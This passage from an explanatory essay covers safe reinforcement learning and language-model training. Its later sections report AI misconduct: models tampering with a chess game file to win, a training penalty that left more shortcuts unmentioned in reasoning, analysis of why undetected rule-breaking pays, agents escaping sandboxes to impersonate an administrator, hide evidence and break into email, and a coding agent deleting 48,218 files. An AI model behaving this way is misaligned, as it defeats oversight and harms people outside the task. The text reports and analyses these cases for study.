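Plaut and colleagues mathematically analysed learners that can ask a mentor what to do. They assume that an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. Even so, in the worst case, a learner either has to keep asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn in the ordinary way, their algorithm asks less and less often, and its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. The learner does not need to experience a catastrophe to achieve this.

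Prior knowledge can also be wrong. The doctors who tested TGN1412 had data from monkeys, but the drug's target is distributed differently on human immune cells. *SafeExplorer* (2026) found a similar danger in simulated walking robots, where a recovery controller takes over when a fall is near. A good controller reduced falls during training but did not eliminate them. Some very poor controllers caused about three times as many falls as ordinary PPO and prevented the robot from learning its task.

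Several learned systems now work in areas where mistakes can do serious harm. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, about the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over that distance, a reduction of 82%, which implies that about 185 occurred. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths fell by 95%. At the 2013 national rate, human driving would have led to about three deaths, too few for a precise comparison of death rates. These results are strong evidence that a machine can drive more safely than people, but they do not contradict the argument against trial and error. Waymo reviews its system's safety before putting it on public roads, so passengers do not ride with a system that is still exploring at random.

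Reinforcement learning has also chosen insulin doses for real patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports on a system that learned from a computer model of patients and passed a series of tests before it treated 16 people. Their average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none of them had an episode of severely low blood sugar. But with only 16 patients, the risk of such an episode could still be as high as 17% per patient (at 95% confidence), and the trial had no comparison group. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes an algorithm that learned from the records of 5,228 patients instead of trying doses on them.

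Progress has been slower on power grids. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) lists safety constraints, the number of trials needed and rare emergencies as obstacles to practical use. Malik's simulations illustrate the problem of rare emergencies. A policy trained with PPO kept a small grid running for an average of 164 of 200 possible steps in normal conditions, but for fewer than 50 after a transmission line failed.

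## Ways of learning with fewer real mistakes

A system can avoid harmful mistakes by running its trials in a simulator. Malik's power-grid policy failed in one, so nobody lost electricity when the small simulated grid went down. A system can also learn from records of what people have already done, maximise its reward under a limit on harm, or have people judge dangerous acts that it has generated but not carried out. Each method uses a substitute for real mistakes and fails where the substitute is wrong.

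### Practising in a simulator

A simulator is a program that predicts what each action leads to. The policy trains in it by ordinary trial and error, and the developer then installs the finished policy in a real machine. DQN and AlphaGo needed no such transfer because they trained on the games they were meant to play. A simulated road differs from a real one, and training can produce a policy that depends on the difference. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that the policy learned to exploit an error in the simulator's physics and took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, until the researchers limited the grip of the tyres.

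The usual protection is to vary the simulator, a method called *domain randomization*. Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated car its own friction and multiplied its steering and acceleration by factors between 0.9 and 1.1. The policy could not observe these values, so it had to learn to drive in a way that worked across the whole range. The researchers then moved their policies to CARLA, a simulator in which cars respond to the controls in a more complicated way. Policies trained without the varied steering and acceleration made no meaningful progress there because they steered too much or too little.

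A policy learned in simulation can work very well on a real machine. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* describes a table tennis robot whose control policy learned entirely in simulation and then played with a real mechanical arm. Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* reports that in April 2025 the robot won three of five matches against elite players, who trained 20 hours a week on average, and lost both of its matches against professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that the robot beat seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, including Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the world.

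Table tennis suits training in simulation. A ball's flight follows known physics, the opponent affects the robot only through the ball, and a miss loses one point. Traffic is harder to simulate because other people react to the car, and no known equation describes how. Developers often fill the simulated road with copies of the policy, so that cars learn by self-play as AlphaGo did. But unlike a Go player, who only has to win, a driver has to share customs with everyone else on the road, and copies of one policy can settle on different customs.

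Sisask and colleagues trained their policies this way on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use them. One policy went through 57 years of simulated driving in 8 to 10 days. They then tested it in 63 situations where two cars, both driven by copies of the policy, would collide if neither slowed down. One car was on a main road and the other on a side road. No cars collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road, which a human driver on the main road would not expect to do. Hiding the lines that mark where to yield changed the outcome in only one case.

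The policy also treated pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind them in 71% and cut in front of them in 15%. In training, the simulated pedestrians had followed fixed paths whatever the cars did, and the reward had no term for giving way to them.

Some of these faults would remain in a more realistic simulator. A flaw in the reward let some cars avoid the penalty for crossing a red light by swerving into the oncoming lane, where the simulated stop line did not reach. The policies were also about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system that did far better on the same CARLA tests. Sisask and colleagues consider their policies' collision rates too high for real roads.

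Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, directly compared how a driving policy performs among copies of itself and among people. The policy received a reward of +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and it trained by self-play for the equivalent of about 63 years. They tested it on 10,000 recorded traffic scenes, once with copies of it driving the other cars and once with the other road users repeating their recorded movements.

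To try to fix this, the researchers first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. They then repeated the self-play with a KL penalty, like the one in RLHF, for departing from that network's choices.

| Training | Collisions with copies of itself | Collisions with replayed people | Collisions with replayed people that the policy caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
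| Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Imitation of 52 days of human driving | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |

Self-play alone produced a policy that collided almost three times as often with replayed human drivers as with copies of itself. Adding half an hour of human data cut the collisions the policy caused by two-thirds, but increased the share of scenes in which it drove off the road from 0.6% to 1.4%. The test is a simulation in which the recorded drivers cannot brake or swerve to avoid the policy's car, so it measures whether the policy fits in with what people did on one occasion, but not how they would respond to it.

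Domain randomization is less helpful for simulating pedestrians than for simulating tyre friction. A developer can measure the grip of real tyres and train on a range of values around it. To do the same for pedestrians, the developer would need to know the range of ways they might react to an approaching driverless car, including reactions they have only because it is driverless.

### Learning from records

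*Offline learning* uses recorded states, actions and outcomes, such as those in a hospital's files, so it needs no simulator and no new actions during training. The training itself harms nobody, since every action in the records has already happened. DPO on a fixed set of comparisons is a form of offline learning.

Learning from existing records is difficult when they don't contain some of the possible actions. Suppose a hospital has given many patients a low or a medium dose of a drug and has never given a high one. The true values of the three doses for a certain kind of patient are 5, 6 and −10, because the high dose is dangerous. A Q-learning network can learn the first two values from the records. It also has to output a number for the high dose, and if it continues the trend, it will output 7.

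Q-learning then makes the error worse. Its targets use the value of the best action in the next state, and the high dose now appears to be the best. With a discount of 0.9 and no immediate reward, an earlier treatment that leads to this state gets a target of 0.9 × 7, or 6.3, instead of the correct 0.9 × 6, or 5.4. The inflated value spreads backwards through the network just as a real reward would. Even if the network's estimates for untried actions were too low as often as too high, taking the maximum would tend to select one that was too high.

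An ordinary learner would correct the mistake by giving the high dose and seeing the result, at a patient's expense. An offline learner never gets that correction, so it needs another reason to distrust the number. *Pessimistic* methods supply one by marking down the value of actions for which there is little evidence. A simple version subtracts 10/√n from each estimate, where n is the number of patients in the records who received that dose:

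| Dose | Patients | True value | Network's estimate | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 400 | 6 | 6 | 5.5 |
| High | 0 | −10 | 7 | Excluded |

The deduction grows without limit as n approaches zero, so the policy rules out the high dose and chooses the medium one. If four patients had received the high dose and happened to do well, its estimate would be 7 − 5 = 2, and the policy would still choose the medium dose.

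Counting works only when the same situation recurs, which is rare in detailed medical data. Some methods therefore train several networks and measure uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. Another method, conservative Q-learning, adds a term to the loss that lowers the network's high value estimates and raises its estimates for the actions in the records. The KL penalty in RLHF similarly discourages answers that the starting model would hardly ever have written. Pessimism keeps the policy close to what people already do, so a pessimistic learner will not recommend the best treatment if no doctor in the records tried it.

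The best-known medical test of offline learning is in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about the doses. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician, a system that learned from the records of about 17,000 stays in intensive care. It chose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours, and its reward depended on whether the patient survived. On average it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. In a separate set of about 79,000 stays, deaths were least common among patients whose doctors gave the doses the system would have recommended.

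That result does not show that following the system's advice would save lives. Doctors may depart from the usual doses mainly for patients who are hard to treat, and those patients die more often whatever dose they receive. If the records leave out what alarmed the doctor, they show only an unusual dose followed by a death, and the learner rates the dose as bad. Pessimism does not protect against this error, because adding more records may not remove it.

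Omer Gottesman and colleagues warned in 2018 that such hidden differences between patients could make estimates of a treatment policy's quality misleading. They also warned about statistical noise, which is easy to underestimate when a treatment involves many decisions. If doctors agree with a new policy half the time and each stay involves ten decisions, only one stay in 1,024 follows the policy from start to finish, or about 17 of 17,000. In 2019 Russell Jeter and colleagues examined the AI Clinician's advice for individual patients and disputed that it had learned the best treatment.

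The only way to settle such a dispute is to try the policy. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* that without a simulator, there may be no way to estimate how safe an offline learner is without risking a real accident. Offline learning removes the dangerous trials from training, but treating the first patient with the new policy is still a trial. A hospital can make that trial much less dangerous by requiring a doctor to approve each dose.

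### A limit on expected cost

A large penalty for errors mixes two things that a developer may want to keep apart, how well the system does its task and how much harm it causes. *Constrained reinforcement learning* gives each its own number. Besides the reward r, every action has a cost c, and the aim is to

maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over the policy's behaviour and d is the most average cost the developer will accept. The standard way to solve this is to combine the two in a *Lagrangian*, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives for language models as

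E[r − λ(c − d)].

The *multiplier* λ, which is never negative, sets how much reward a unit of cost cancels. Training alternates between adjusting the policy to raise the Lagrangian and adjusting λ, which rises if the average cost is above the limit d and falls if it is below. The developer therefore chooses the acceptable amount of harm, and the algorithm finds the penalty that achieves it. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, call λ a "shadow price for harmfulness".

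Suppose a chatbot can answer a risky question in detail, with a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, or cautiously, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0. It starts out giving each answer half the time, and the weight of the KL penalty is 1. By the formula for the best policy under that penalty, the odds of the detailed answer are exp(2 − λ):

| λ | Detailed answers | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
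| 0 | 88% | 2.8 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 4.2 | 10% | 1.2 | 0.10 |

If d is 0.1, λ has to rise to about 4.2. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the average cost of the best policy never rises as λ rises, which makes the right value easy to search for. They use that value to choose among several finished answers from a model without retraining it.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) were the first to train a language model this way. In ordinary RLHF, raters make one overall choice between two answers, but the more helpful answer to a dangerous request may also be the more harmful. Dai and colleagues had raters judge helpfulness and safety separately. Raters agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of safety comparisons, against 62% when they gave a single verdict.

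The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model in the usual way. The cost model also needed a fixed zero in order to set a limit, and comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Raters therefore also marked each answer as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. Training compared each answer with an imaginary one on the boundary between safe and unsafe, which had a cost of zero, and pushed the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

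Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran three rounds of collecting judgements and training. On their test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness, which on the usual Elo scale means that they would prefer its answer to Alpaca-7B's about 89% of the time.

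The constraint was only one cause of this improvement, because from the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added the successful prompts to its training. A comparison within the first round isolates the constraint's effect better. Dai and colleagues trained other models with a fixed penalty on cost, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Even the moderate weights did worse than the adjustable λ, although GPT-4 was the judge.

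A limit on the average cost still allows harmful answers. The chatbot in the example meets its limit of 0.1 exactly while giving the harmful answer one time in ten. The average also doesn't distinguish a policy that often does slight harm from one that very rarely does something terrible. In Safe RLHF, safe answers can offset harmful ones because safe answers have negative costs. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 have an average cost of zero.

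Dai and colleagues first set a limit on the harm in every answer, but replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee safety for every possible answer to every prompt. Chittepu and colleagues cite a later method that instead requires high statistical confidence that the model is safe, and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. These methods address rare, severe harm more directly, but they still depend on a learned measure of harm. The measure Dai and colleagues used, a cost model trained on data from all three rounds, correctly classified answers as safe or unsafe 86% of the time.

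The limit also describes the policy that training is supposed to produce. Like a fixed penalty, λ takes effect only after something has gone wrong, so a robot learning in a real kitchen would have to break things before λ could affect what it learns. This hardly matters for a language model, because its practice answers harm nobody.

A hard block, such as the heat limit on a robot's motors, applies from the first action. But as Seurin and colleagues observe, designing such limits takes expert knowledge of the system, and someone must foresee the danger.

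### Judging imagined behaviour

People can often recognise a danger when they see it, even if they could not have listed it beforehand. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, use this ability before the system acts. Their method, ReQueST, has three steps:

1. A network learns from recorded behaviour to predict what happens after each action. This *world model* is in effect a learned simulator.
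2. The program uses the world model to compose imagined sequences of behaviour. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and a reward model learns from the labels.
3. The agent acts in the real environment by planning ahead. It predicts the results of possible actions with the world model, scores them with the reward model and takes the best.

Human labels are expensive, so it matters a great deal which imagined sequences ReQueST shows the person. Some are sequences on which several reward models disagree, and some are unlike anything the person has labelled. Others have the highest predicted reward, so that the person can catch behaviour the reward model wrongly scores highly. Gao and colleagues saw such errors only after optimising against a reward model, whereas ReQueST is designed to find them before the agent acts. The remaining sequences have the lowest predicted reward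 and show dangerous acts that a sensible agent would rarely commit, and that would otherwise be missing from the data.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a simple navigation task with a goal in one corner and a trap in the opposite one. The agent started near the goal during training and near the trap in the test. Methods that used feedback only on real behaviour collected almost no examples of the trap. Their reward models classified none of the unsafe positions as unsafe, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model classified all of those positions correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

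The researchers had designed the task to produce this contrast, and the labels came from a program with access to the right answers, not from a person. The safety argument also had a gap, because the world model had learned from an agent moving at random. In a real setting, random movement might cause the damage the method is meant to prevent.

Rahtz and colleagues dealt with both weaknesses by using real people throughout. In their three-dimensional game, the agent collects apples in an arena and can fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, and the world model learned from their play. Contractors then spent just 10 hours watching short videos generated by the world model and drawing a curve for each one to show how good or bad each moment was, with low values near the edge.

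An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learned to eat all three apples, but it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, and its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena. Contractors made all of those falls while exploring. The researchers also removed every fall from the data and trained again, which made no significant difference to the agent's safety. So the agent could learn to avoid the edge even though neither it nor its world model had experienced a fall.

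In a second version of the game, the reward signal depended on the distance between two blocks in the arena. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high level, and mostly ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent could do the task, because its reward came from people's judgements and they had marked touching the blocks as bad. The researchers still had to add a hand-written bonus for eating an apple. Contractors had scored the agent for being close to an apple, so without the bonus the best policy would have been to stand beside one forever.

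ReQueST resembles RLHF in that people judge examples of behaviour, a reward model learns from their judgements, and new examples reveal its errors. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of behaviour that a simulated robot had actually carried out in its simulator. RLHF for language models is closer to ReQueST, because a rater who rejects an answer recommending a fatal dose is judging a dangerous act that nobody has carried out. The rater can see what is wrong with a chatbot's answer by reading it. An agent that moves through the world also needs a prediction of what its actions would do. The world model supplies that prediction, so the agent can learn what is harmful from human judgement instead of from experience.

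This works only if the imagined example shows the harm. A world model trained without examples of a certain kind of accident may predict that nothing happens, and the person will approve the clip. The arena had a zone near the edge that people could mark as dangerous without seeing a fall. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor. The cup goes from safe to broken almost instantly, and there is no such zone. They suggest training the world model on plastic cups, hoping that what it learns carries over to porcelain. People must also be able to explore the environment safely themselves, which only a few experts can do with a helicopter.

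The person must also be able to recognise the harm from what the example shows. This is easy when the example shows a fall from a ledge, but hard when it involves a drug, unfamiliar software or a system that interferes with its own reward in a way nobody understands. For example, the experts who planned the TGN1412 drug trial judged the dose safe, but it made the volunteers who received it critically ill.

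## Trial and error in today's language models

Some tasks don't need a person to judge the result. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run a piece of software against a set of tests, and return a "verifiable reward" of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, traces the name to Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1. The reward is nearly as clear as AlphaGo's, and developers now use the method to train models that operate computers, where a mistake can destroy someone's work.

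### One training step

The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 and the model writes four answers:

| Answer | Working | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 + 68 | 408 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 340 + 58 | 398 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 340 + 78 | 418 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 350 + 58 | 408 | 1 | +1 |

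The last column is calculated using GRPO. The group's average reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, so a correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and a wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1.

The slot-machine rule shows what such a step does. Suppose the model initially gives the result 408 a probability of 50%, and 398 and 418 a probability of 25% each. With a step size of 1, averaging over the four answers raises the score of 408 by 2/4, or 0.5, and lowers the other two scores by 0.25 each. (The terms for the current probabilities cancel because the advantages add up to zero.) The probability of 408 then rises to 68%. Real training takes much smaller steps on many problems at once.

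Answer 4 is right by luck, because its two mistakes cancel out. The check covers only the final result, so training reinforces the bad arithmetic in answer 4 as strongly as the good arithmetic in answer 1. This matters less over many problems, because faulty steps usually lead to a wrong result.

If all four answers are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

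### Why it became workable

*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a system's ability by the number of failures before its first success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the expected number of failures is (1 − p)/p. The table also gives the chance that a group of answers contains at least one success.

| Success rate | Expected failures before the first success | Chance of a success in 4 answers | Chance of a success in 16 answers |
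|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 4% | 15% |
| 20% | 4 | 59% | 97% |

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, nearly all its computing time goes to groups of sixteen attempts that contain no correct answer, and it learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 20%, almost every group contains at least one correct answer to reinforce. GRPO also gives rare successes more weight. A single correct answer among sixteen gets an advantage of +3.9, and each wrong one gets −0.26.

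Most of the improvement from 0.1% to 20% happens before reinforcement learning starts. In the December 2026 lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) describes a stage between the base model and reinforcement learning that trains the model on high-quality text and worked reasoning. Lambert calls this stage crucial to scaling reinforcement learning well. It gives the model a starting point, as human games did for the original AlphaGo.

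DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made the method widely known. DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to a base model, without any supervised fine-tuning, and called the result R1-Zero. The name recalls AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero began with random weights, whereas R1-Zero began with everything its base model had learned from text. DeepSeek used R1-Zero to supply reasoning behaviour for the full model, which it trained in four stages:

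1. Supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning taught the model to write out its steps.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems made successful reasoning more likely.
3. The model wrote many new answers, and DeepSeek fine-tuned it on a selection of the good ones, a procedure called *rejection sampling*.
4. A last round of reinforcement learning combined checkable problems with general preferences.

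Models trained this way write long reasoning before they answer, and they do better when they write more of it. According to Lambert's introduction, OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 that performance rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power, both during reinforcement learning and when the model answers. For example, if ten times the computing power raises accuracy from 40% to 50%, reaching 60% takes another tenfold increase.

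Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches new abilities or brings out ones the base model already had. Lambert leans towards the second view for most training after the base model, but treats the question as open for reinforcement learning at large scale. Both views have some support. GRPO can reinforce only what the model already produces at least occasionally. But a model that becomes more reliable at simple steps may start solving problems that need ten of them in a row, which it almost never solved before. Raising the success rate of each step from 50% to 85% raises the chance that all ten succeed from about 0.1% to about 20%.

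### From a small share of the computing to the largest

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3. Lambert's lecture compares the two stages for three later models, in *GPU-hours*, the number of processors times the hours they ran:

| Model | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
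| Beam (October 2026) | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | About 0.11 million (estimated) | About 0.44 million | About 4 times |

Beam comes from Reflection AI and Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines. The lecture also shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic, taken together, divide their computing. In that estimate, pretraining falls from 67% of the total in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining rise from 5% to 55%. The figures for the most recent quarters are projections.

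Measuring in GPU-hours somewhat exaggerates the change, because processors spend much of reinforcement learning writing answers, which uses them less fully than pretraining does. Reinforcement learning's share of the actual calculations is therefore smaller than its share of GPU-hours. Even so, the number of trials has grown greatly. Beam made over 100 million attempts at its tasks, about 400 times as many as the answers InstructGPT wrote during reinforcement learning. Each of Beam's attempts took at most about four GPU-minutes.

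Long training runs are worthwhile when the reward comes from an exact check. Karpathy put the limit for RLHF at a few thousand steps, but the open model Olmo 3.1 trained on verifiable rewards for about 28 days on 224 processors. Lambert's introduction reports that its performance was still rising when the developers had to stop training.

### How models game an exact check

Lambert's slides list the absence of a learned reward model and of a "proxy objective" as advantages of verifiable rewards. Verifiable rewards do avoid a learned reward model, but a check is still a proxy for what the developer wants. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts any list of numbers, and tests it on three lists. A program that recognises those three lists and prints stored answers passes every test but cannot sort any other list. The check makes no error, since the program really does pass, but it tests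 too little.

A model that can use the computer may also be able to change the data being checked. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won normally. The earlier o1-preview attempted to tamper in 36% of 123 runs. AlphaGo's reward also depended on whether it won, but it could only make legal moves. The models in the chess experiment could take many other actions, including some that changed the record of the game.

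The experiment shows what these models do when they cannot succeed honestly, which is a much harder test than ordinary work. It tested finished models, so it doesn't show which part of their training produced the behaviour.

Developers can add a penalty for breaking rules, but the penalty applies only when a monitor notices. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the resulting incentives. Suppose a completed task earns 1, an honest attempt succeeds with probability h and a rule-breaking attempt with probability v. If the monitor catches violations with probability q and each one it catches costs L, breaking the rule earns more on average when

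v − qL > h.

In a task with h = 0.2, v = 0.9, q = 0.1 and L = 5, honest attempts earn 0.2 on average and rule-breaking attempts earn 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so training favours breaking the rule. A penalty above 7 would reverse this, but if the model gets better at avoiding the monitor and q falls to 0.05, the penalty has to exceed 14. Baum therefore warns that more training can make an agent less safe, and that improving the monitor leads to a "cat-and-mouse game".

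The inequality also suggests that a more capable model may have less to gain from cheating on the same task, a reason for optimism that Baum's abstract does not mention. If the model improves enough to succeed honestly 80% of the time, the reward for honesty is 0.8, while the reward for breaking the rule is still only 0.4. However, developers tend to give more capable models harder tasks.

Baum argues that the same pressure can affect a model's reasoning, even if nobody grades the reasoning. GRPO gives every token of a successful answer the same advantage, including the reasoning at the start. If the model reasons that a safety rule doesn't apply, then breaks the rule and succeeds, training reinforces the excuse along with the action.

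### A penalty on the wrong text

Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating, because models frequently mention a shortcut before taking it. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally penalised such mentions in one training run, when a penalty meant for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning.

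Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Wording about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who measured cheating only by the wording would have thought it had fallen by more than half, but the solutions themselves pointed to a rise. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start.

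In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. This evidence comes from a small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the figures may not carry over to larger runs. Even at the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts in its reasoning, so reading it remained useful.

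Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The drawback of this policy is that the developer deliberately leaves the reasoning alone even when it shows evidence of cheating. The developer can still penalise the cheating itself when a check of the solution detects it, but that penalty depends on the check being accurate.

### Christiano's warning

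Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiment with the backflipping robot, thinks this weakness in training could lead to catastrophe. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he meant AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and a person who wants to stop them is as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano puts the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview for *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

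In *Sock puppets*, an account of the lectures, Field (2026) reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, described RLHF as a temporary fix because it rewards a high score instead of teaching a system to help people. As systems become more capable, they find more ways to score highly that their graders miss. Christiano also gives about a one-in-three chance that, if developers do not slow down, they will have AI far better than people at almost everything within a year. People would have little chance of competing with or controlling such systems. He expects better graders and fixes for known exploits to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

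These probabilities are one expert's judgement, and the evidence for the steps of the argument is uneven. The chess experiment and Google's training run support the claim that models game their rewards. But seeking control over people goes much further than editing a file to win a game. Golechha and colleagues tested part of the link between the two at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, by training open models on coding tasks with exploitable rewards. The models consistently learned to exploit the rewards, but this spread to other kinds of misbehaviour only in some models and some runs.

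Some evidence also suggests that developers can reduce gaming. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub (2025), wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". On this view, gaming is an ordinary engineering fault, and each generation of models behaves better than the last because developers find exploits, repair the checks and train again.

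Hubinger remains very worried about later models, and his post predates the incidents of 2026. The engineering view depends on developers noticing the faults that remain, but a lower measured rate of cheating could mean either less cheating or better concealment. Baum points out that an agent able to tell safety training apart from ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rules only during safety training. The measured fall in cheating is therefore better evidence about today's routine tasks than about the systems that worry Christiano, which do work people cannot check.

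### Agents practise in sandboxes

During most of the training described so far, a wrong answer harmed nobody. But an *agent* acts in a series of steps, such as opening files, running programs and sending messages, and each step can change something that matters to someone. The argument against trial and error where mistakes do harm therefore applies again to agents.

Developers deal with this by letting agents practise in *sandboxes*, isolated copies of a computer that they can reset after every attempt. An agent that deletes all the files in a sandbox fails the task, but the next attempt starts with a fresh copy. According to Lambert's lecture, current training uses about a million such environments, and large runs use more than 10,000 processors for weeks.

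A sandbox is more realistic than a driving simulator in one respect, because a copied file behaves exactly like the original. Other parts of an agent's work are as hard to copy as traffic. The sandbox has no colleague who needs the file tomorrow or customer who reads the email. A policy can therefore learn to delete a folder as a quick way to tidy up, because nobody needed its contents during training.

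Agents have also got out of their sandboxes and done things that nobody had authorised, including breaking into online sites. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, September 2026) counted three major incidents of this kind. In one of them, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on their tasks. Some of their edits appeared under an administrator's name with one Latin letter replaced by a Cyrillic letter that looks the same.

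Another incident happened while the UK AI Security Institute was testing agents' hacking skills. As Christiano described it in Toronto, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the project's maintainers got in the way, the agent hid evidence, broke into a maintainer's email and created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable.

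Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue", because the word implies they are like people and obscures other important issues. The objection has some force, since an agent that has learned to complete tasks by any method that works can impersonate an administrator without wishing to rebel. But the owner of the wiki has the same problem whatever the agent's motives. The people affected had not agreed to take part in a test, and the developers or testers who ran the agents had intended the sandbox to protect such people.

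Training an agent entirely inside a data centre also does not limit what it can do afterwards. In the interview with Patel, Christiano explained why a system trained this way could still be so capable that people would have very little chance of controlling it. A sandbox limits the harm from an agent's mistakes during training, but not after people put the agent to work.

### Forty-eight thousand files

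In September 2026, a software developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had deleted 48,218 of their working files (InternetUA, *Я щось зламав* ["I broke something"], 2026).

The developer was working on software for analysing historical stock options data, and had told the agent to repair copies of the files and leave the originals alone. The first ten of eleven repair tasks went well. The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy that the developer called the "mirror", and the agent began by clearing out the old one. But the old mirror contained 614 *junctions*, Windows folders that point to another location on the computer, and these led to the developer's real files. The agent did not recognise the junctions as pointers, so it followed them and deleted the files it found there.

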